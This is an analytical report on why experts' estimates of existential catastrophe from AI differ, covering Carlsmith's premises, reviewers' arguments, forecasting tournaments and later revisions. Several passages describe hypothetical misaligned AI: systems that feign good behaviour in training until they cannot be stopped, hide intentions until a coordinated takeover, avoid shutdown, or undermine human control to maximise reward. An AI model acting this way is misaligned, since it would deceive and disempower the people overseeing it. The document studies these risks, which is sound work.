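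Soares expects this ability to arrive suddenly, because what a mind can achieve doesn't rise smoothly with how well it thinks. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If AI crosses such a gap quickly, it will spend little time at the level where it can do a trillion dollars of damage but cannot kill everyone. Carlsmith found this comparison fairly convincing. He was less sure of Soares's claim that being 90% of the way to a powerful technology is worth little, since the first aeroplanes were poor and improved gradually.

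This account ends badly even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, provided it takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years of useful practice on weaker systems before then, with growing help from AI tools.

Soares also thinks people would fail to act on any warning they got. He predicted that even after COVID-19, governments would not stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Only a few academics defend that research, whereas huge companies profit from AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, countries might ban the research and threaten to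 bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change minds, but thought AI was unlikely to be capable of that much harm but no more.

Soares's quick answers to the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Each is at most 2.4 times Carlsmith's answer, but their product is 13 times his product. Carlsmith also attributed the gap to accumulated differences, since he gives some weight to the hopeful answer on many points where Soares is above 90%.

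#### Kokotajlo: warning shots that never come

Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways a suitable one could fail to occur. He also doubted that society would respond well. He gave 90% for high-impact failures and 95% for disempowerment.

A forum discussion of why there might be no warning shots compared misaligned AI systems to sailors planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain gets no warning, although no sailor has suddenly become more capable or more treacherous. Misaligned AI systems could likewise wait until they expected to win. Another participant objected that if a group of AI systems goes from barely able to deceive anyone to able to take over together, the group itself has made a jump, and the usual arguments against sudden jumps would apply to it too.

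Warning shots also help only if people can learn from them. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers "Maybe" and uses the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 as an example. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause and fix it. The page contrasts this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted.

A warning shot is also evidence that AI is dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four to six experts per question about one kind of warning shot. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if the warning shot happened as if it did not. Such an event is more likely in a world where AI is already hard to control, so their answers do not mean they expected the warning itself to cause harm.

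Anonymous 1, unlike Kokotajlo, expected early problems to prompt people to prevent large ones. Nanda suggested a separate premise for warning shots, which would have distinguished disagreement over whether warnings would occur from disagreement over whether people would act on them.

#### Aschenbrenner: correction by many competing actors

Aschenbrenner treats a misaligned AI as one more dangerous agent in a world that already contains many. He considers China such an agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and argues that competition still keeps it in check. People facing a rogue AI would have other AI systems to defend their networks, and could stop chip shipments to it or destroy its data centres. He thinks society is, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and cites the halt to a COVID-19 vaccine over very rare side effects.

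He allows two main exceptions. One is "foom", an extremely rapid rise in an AI system's abilities that leaves everyone else far behind. The other is deception by many AI systems at once, lasting for years while people hand them more and more control. He finds the second implausible because rival countries would have to trust similar systems with their militaries, and any one system could expose the others.

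Carlsmith's best reply is that humans compete fiercely and no single person rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power. Competition among misaligned AI systems could leave humans in the same position as chimpanzees. To stay competitive, people would need aligned systems of their own or some other lasting advantage, and Carlsmith thought any other advantage would be temporary at best.

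He also saw an obvious way for many systems to fail together without coordinating. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, every one that gets built will be misaligned. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest when the threat is a single rogue system, and weaker if the systems defending people are also misaligned.

#### Garfinkel: selecting for behavior that does not seek power

Garfinkel agreed that most possible goals would give a capable planner reasons to seek power, but he doubted that this reveals much about the systems developers would actually train. His simplest example is a toy car that can switch on its engine. Doing so makes many more movements possible, so almost any goal for the car's movements requires it. But if people give the car negative feedback whenever it starts the engine, it soon learns to leave it off. Adding more speeds makes the engine useful for even more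 goals, but doesn't make it any harder for the car to learn to leave it off.

For a more complex system, Garfinkel saw a wide gap between a helpful assistant and a competent world conqueror. A system that learned gradually from feedback would probably make many clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation before it became good at either, and people would notice and penalise those attempts. Some technologies naturally fail in dangerous ways, as aeroplanes do when they crash, while no sensible way of making trousers would accidentally produce a pair that explodes. He thought it was still an open question where AI falls between the two.

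The usual counterexample is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Garfinkel pointed out that violence often helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for murder. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes another difference. Developers first train current AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, so the systems learn early what people mean by words like "honesty". This makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives, although a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

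Carlsmith mainly worried about systems that behave well for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge whatever the consequences. If it also understood that harming people now would get it switched off, it would behave well until nobody could stop it, and its trainers would reward it for this. Garfinkel accepted that planning could make training riskier, since a system might try out dangerous strategies in simulations that people cannot interpret, but he was unsure by how much.

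Carlsmith's 15% for alignment difficulty depends heavily on whether good behavior in training is evidence of good goals. He conceded that his account of deception is quite specific, and later called his report's discussion of instrumental convergence one of its weakest parts.

#### Wallace: understanding goals in order to build the system

Wallace suspected that people will have to understand an AI system's goals and motivations to build an APS system. He doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. This could explain his low probabilities for both timelines (10%) and alignment difficulty (30%). On this view, APS systems are delayed until people gain that understanding, which they can then also use to make the systems safe.

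If this is right, the arrival of APS systems is partly good news about alignment. But if developers built one by training a large model that nobody understood, Wallace would have been wrong on both premises. The tenfold rise in his total once APS systems are feasible assumes that alignment difficulty stays at 30%. Replacing that with Lifland's 75% and keeping Wallace's other answers gives a risk of about 43%, so one discovery about how developers build these systems could raise his 2% estimate more than twentyfold.

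### The importance of an abrupt jump

Soares expects a sudden gain in capability, and Aschenbrenner names one as an exception to his optimism, so some of the spread may come from this issue. If Aschenbrenner became certain of a jump, he might adopt Soares's 95% for disempowerment and count every takeover as a catastrophe, because people would have no chance to stop the worst systems. His total would then rise from 0.5% to about 5%, which on a logarithmic scale is a little under half of the way to the 69% from Soares's quick answers. The remaining factor of 14 would come from differences over timelines, incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures.

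The same two changes would raise Garfinkel's total only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because Garfinkel mostly expects developers to avoid the problem before a jump could matter. They would raise Wallace's product only from 1.7% to 2.2%, because Wallace expects no APS systems by 2070. The new figures are probably somewhat low, since a jump would also leave less time to solve alignment.

High totals don't require a sudden jump in AI progress either. Lifland worried that any one of many developers might deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith gave substantial weight to a scenario in which misaligned systems around the world gain power in separate ways, over perhaps less than five years, while people fail to coordinate. Even Soares thought that how well people have prepared for the final stage of AI development matters more than whether it lasts three months or three years. He and Aschenbrenner differ over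 sudden progress much more than the pessimists differ from Garfinkel or Wallace over it.

### An eight-week attempt to resolve the disagreement

The reviewers wrote separately and mostly responded to Carlsmith rather than to one another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project that brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 22 participants in two groups of 11. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community.

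Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. Over that time, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well.

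#### Different cruxes

The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused mostly on those that would be resolved by 2030. A good crux has an uncertain answer and a large effect on a person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen. If it happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it must be for the person's estimates to be consistent.

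One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves without human help and avoiding shutdown. Yet for the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their forecasts by only 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from different expectations about the events they examined, which ran up to 2030.

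The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. In terms of Carlsmith's premises, the concerned group mainly wanted evidence about how difficult alignment is, and the sceptics about whether misaligned systems would do serious damage. Answering one group's questions might barely change the other group's views.

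Some differences went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

#### Narrower gaps over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. The median probability of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'.

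The longer period is only part of the explanation, because the two questions also covered different outcomes. The question about 2100 covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The longer-term question added outcomes such as the loss of half the human population or very low well-being. A commenter on the study thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, so the broader definition alone could make a large difference.

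The forecasts of when AI will take charge show the disagreement about speed more clearly. Both groups thought that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would probably exist by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics apparently expected centuries to pass between these two developments, perhaps because physical abilities also matter and some tasks will still need people.

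Some people who gave low estimates were still concerned. One sceptic considered even a 1% risk high. Another thought policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

People may also disagree because some of them have never encountered the main arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Most were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Respondents who thought catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off.

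The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. In the paper's table, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The abstract's figure, that only 21% had heard of it, doesn't fit the table.) Safety researchers rated the claim that people can always turn off misbehaving AI 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics rated it 2.9.

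Field concludes that communication about safety should start by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the survey cannot show that learning them makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about the risks or become safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, and only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

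Unfamiliarity is an even weaker explanation for the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers, who had a long report on these ideas to read before answering. Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, has published detailed criticism of instrumental convergence. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could summarise the arguments for concern after weeks of work, but their estimate was still 0.12%. Familiarity may help explain why AI researchers in general worry less than safety researchers, but people who know the arguments well still disagree about how strong they are.

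### Spread from other causes

Noise in the individual answers can explain some differences between totals without a scenario model. Suppose two people hold identical beliefs, but each of their six answers is too high or too low by a random factor of 1.3. The products of their answers would typically differ by a factor of about 2.5. Noise of this size could easily produce the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Tarsney's 3.5%, but not a hundredfold gap. It can also change which premise appears to matter most, especially when two factors are as close as 5 and 5.7.

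The wording of the question can also produce large gaps between estimates. One respondent to the 2021 poll had an answer of 50% or about 15%, depending on how they read the question. Similar averages, meanwhile, can hide deep disagreement, as they did for the scenarios in the 2020 survey.

The choice of participants affects the spread of estimates. Open Philanthropy deliberately included some likely dissenters among Carlsmith's reviewers, and Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two groups because they disagreed with each other. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore cannot show how divided the field is. Measuring that would require a random sample from a defined population.

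The reasons people give may not be what produced their numbers, either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think this is most likely because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests new evidence, but conformity could have the same effect. If members of a group have both their numbers and their arguments in common, an outsider cannot tell from a written review which came first.

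## Judging the numbers against what has happened since

Each total from 2020–2023 is a probability for a single event, so it can't be scored like a month of rain forecasts. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the answers, and if it doesn't, most of them will look about equally good. Suppose 2070 arrives without a catastrophe. Garfinkel's answers implied a 99.6% chance of that and Carlsmith's a 95% chance, so the outcome would be evidence for Garfinkel's number over Carlsmith's by a factor of only 1.05. Soares gave it at most a 23% chance, so the factor between Garfinkel and Soares would be about 4.3. Even then, someone who had started out evenly split between those two would still give Soares a 19% chance of having had the better number. Survival to the end of 2026 is much weaker evidence, since most of the period is still to come.

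The premises about timelines and incentives are the easiest to check, and a trillion dollars of damage would also be easy to detect. Alignment difficulty is harder to settle because it requires comparing the systems people have built with safer ones they might have built instead. The last two premises, that AI permanently disempowers humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, could be checked only after the disempowerment, when the answer would be of little use.

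### The timelines premise

AI at the end of 2026 meets at least the first part of Carlsmith's definition, advanced capability. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes scientific research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month that autumn. Developers also sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the models behind them can describe what would happen if someone tried to switch them off.

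The timelines premise only requires that systems which pursue objectives in Carlsmith's sense become possible and affordable by 2070. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar, and more than forty years remain, so treating the premise as true is a small assumption. A strict reader could still dispute whether these agents pursue objectives in that sense or merely follow instructions. The table shows how the product of each person's answers changes when the timelines premise is set to 100% and the other answers stay the same.

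| Person | Timelines answer | Product of all premises | Product with timelines at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 11% | 15% |
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
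| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% |

This is arithmetic on answers from 2021 to 2023, and the last column is not anyone's present view. (Anonymous 2 is missing because that reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty.)

The median of the eleven reviewers rises from 3.5% to 14%. Much of this fourfold increase comes from Wallace moving from the lower half of the list to the upper half, and the two answers near the middle, 6.4% and 14%, happen to be far apart. The spread shrinks much less than the median grows. Soares's product was about 190 times Garfinkel's and is now 67 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of the gap between them remains, so most of their disagreement was about something other than when the technology would arrive.

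Some reviewers' new products are probably too low. Each reviewer's answer for alignment difficulty averaged over every arrival date up to 2070, but an early arrival leaves researchers less time to prepare. Wallace's product is the clearest case. His 30% for alignment difficulty probably rested on his suspicion that people would have to understand an APS system's goals to build one. Developers instead train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", as Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

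The incentives premise also looks close to settled. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly five times the level a year earlier. That revenue comes from all kinds of AI products, including ones that plan very little, so it is only indirect evidence about APS systems. Nanda and Anonymous 1 were the reviewers most doubtful about this premise after Thorstad. Setting it to 100% too would double their products, to 28% for Nanda and 5% for Anonymous 1.

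### Whether the worried forecast better

If nobody can score the overall probabilities of catastrophe, people could perhaps score the forecasters on questions that resolve sooner and trust the more accurate ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was designed partly for this purpose. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

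By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published its assessment in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do, and both groups had thought all four unlikely:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
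| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts, who were the more worried group, forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters, giving what happened two and a half times the probability. That may be simply because experts expect more of their own fields. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50.

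Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their long-term risk estimates and found correlations close to zero. This test combined questions about AI with others on hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so it could miss a link confined to AI. Any such link may also have been weak. A comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Participants who made similar forecasts for 2024 will get similar accuracy scores for that year, even if they disagree about the risk by 2100.

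Even taking the AI results at face value would not change a reader's estimate of extinction risk much. A reader who trusted both groups equally would start at 1.7%, the average of their estimates. Reweighting the groups by the average probabilities in the table would raise that to 2.3%, and no reweighting could raise it above the experts' own 3%.

Forecasters could also have been wrong about how fast AI would progress and still stand by their view of the danger. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. Superforecasters who learned that AI was coming faster than they thought would therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be half the experts' original estimate.

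In a newer survey, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for technical benchmarks were mostly close to the results. They expected the best system to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a hacking benchmark (62%, when the result was 82%) and much too low for revenue ($16 billion, when the result was $30.4 billion), so worry about AI had not led them to exaggerate its progress. However, the survey had no comparable group of sceptics, and respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected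 this later.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can become calibrated on AGI itself. These tournaments would help identify good judges of the premise about timelines, but they cannot show whether the same people are good judges of disempowerment.

### Revisions since 2023

Some people who gave numbers in 2020–2023 have since changed them. Carlsmith had already gone from 5% to above 10% by May 2022. In a review that year, Lifland gave a 65% chance to Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and according to Epoch AI, his median date for AGI was at one point around 2031. AGI is usually a more demanding standard than APS, so this is a large change from his 65%.

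Christiano has made the most detailed revisions. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and explained why in a statement with two figures in a footnote. In November he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that by a takeover he meant AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week after the warning, he discussed the risk again on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

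| Date in 2026 | Period | Assumption about developers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | One year | Whatever he actually expects | 4% |
| 9 September | Three years | Whatever he actually expects | 15% |
| Early November | Three years | They continue as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | One year | Whatever he actually expects | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
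| 16 November | One year | They go full speed, without precautions that slow them much | "significantly more than" 10% |

Christiano's estimate of the risk for the coming year probably rose in the ten weeks after he gave a figure of 4%, because he cited the recent run of mathematical results as a reason for his darker view, but it is unclear by how much. He said the risk was more like 10% than 1%. Someone who still believed 4% could say the same, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The headline over Constantin's article gives the risk as "about 10%", so a newspaper reader could easily conclude that his estimate had risen from 4% to 10%.

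The estimates of 15% and about 50% cover the same three years but need not conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. The higher estimate assumes that nobody slows AI development. Christiano hoped that governments would slow it sharply, although he thought the risk would remain very high even then.

Christiano's reasons mainly concern speed. In the September statement, he expected that AI could take over all AI research within several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve their successors, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so. He also thought that training agents to maximise reward could lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility. On the podcast, he also worried that the companies' security is so weak that if one of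 them paused for safety reasons, somebody could steal its models and carry on.

In Patel's interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of takeover at well above 10% on the same assumption. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, these figures roughly imply that the chance of takeover given superintelligence is well above 30%.

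It is less clear whether Christiano now thinks AI is more dangerous overall. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, without a deadline. If that estimate still holds, the 15% would put about two thirds of the risk before the end of 2029. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually "and be made safe", which suggests that he has changed his mind. But that earlier belief is hard to reconcile with a 22% chance of takeover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. The published numbers fit Mowshowitz's account better.

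Christiano presents the September figures as a rough indication of how big he thinks the problem is, and does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

### The objection from policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of, say, 10% does not provide one. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private decisions.

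Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to an AI takeover has happened. An astronomer can work out the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third way is judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A person's judgment can still deserve trust if that person has a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that no record could show skill at estimating very small risks.

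In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their average scores are nearly the same. With a floor of ε, the gap between those averages is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart takes of the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when ε is 1%. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

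Those numbers assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions were about events with true chances below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A patient organisation could run such a test to identify people who are good at estimating small probabilities, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that skill with rare storms or rare bankruptcies may not carry over to AI.

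Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting. They also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages forecasters with a wide range of plausible values to report the upper end, because it imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. The first argument is hard to dismiss, but the second is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a note, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range. Someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%, which is near the top of the range but is also the right probability for them to act on.

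Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who did want to use the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research had found trained forecasters more accurate. They also wrote that skill at predicting AI milestones would be meaningful evidence. A year later, the milestone results counted against their advice, because the superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI and no better overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had feared the opposite bias, but in estimates of risk rather than progress.

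The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument came from a commenter on their essay. If nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can confidently say that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make things worse, yet they say both. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This works well against a ban on harmless research. It works less well if the research might kill people, because leaving developers alone then also imposes a risk on others without their consent. The dispute is about how likely that is. A government that declines to use a number still has to decide whether the risk justifies a law, and it will still be relying on somebody's guess.

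### The objection to asking at all

In 2025, Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is extreme, objected that a bare "p(doom)" hides how much the outcome depends on what people do. He would rather ask which policy would prevent extinction.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. It makes sense to ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to stop it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecaster told to leave out safety work would have to imagine a company that doesn't care whether its product does what customers ask. The commenter concluded that probabilities of this kind are useless.

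Christiano gave two figures for the same three years, 15% given what he expects people to do and about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Neither figure requires imagining a world without safety work. The difference between them shows how much he thinks depends on slowing down, which a single unlabelled number would not have shown. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

Some of the evidence supports Yudkowsky. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered this techno-optimistic. They would have used that label only for a number about a thousand times smaller. Two officials who agreed on 15% could want very different laws, and asking them about policy would reveal the difference.

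But people can support the same policy for different reasons, just as they can give the same number for different reasons. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to 12. One of his arguments, Constantin reports, is that weak security is bad for US national security because an adversary could steal the technology. Someone who thought the chance of an AI takeover was negligible could support the same pause for that reason alone. An interviewer could distinguish that person's view from Christiano's only by asking each of them how likely they think a takeover is.
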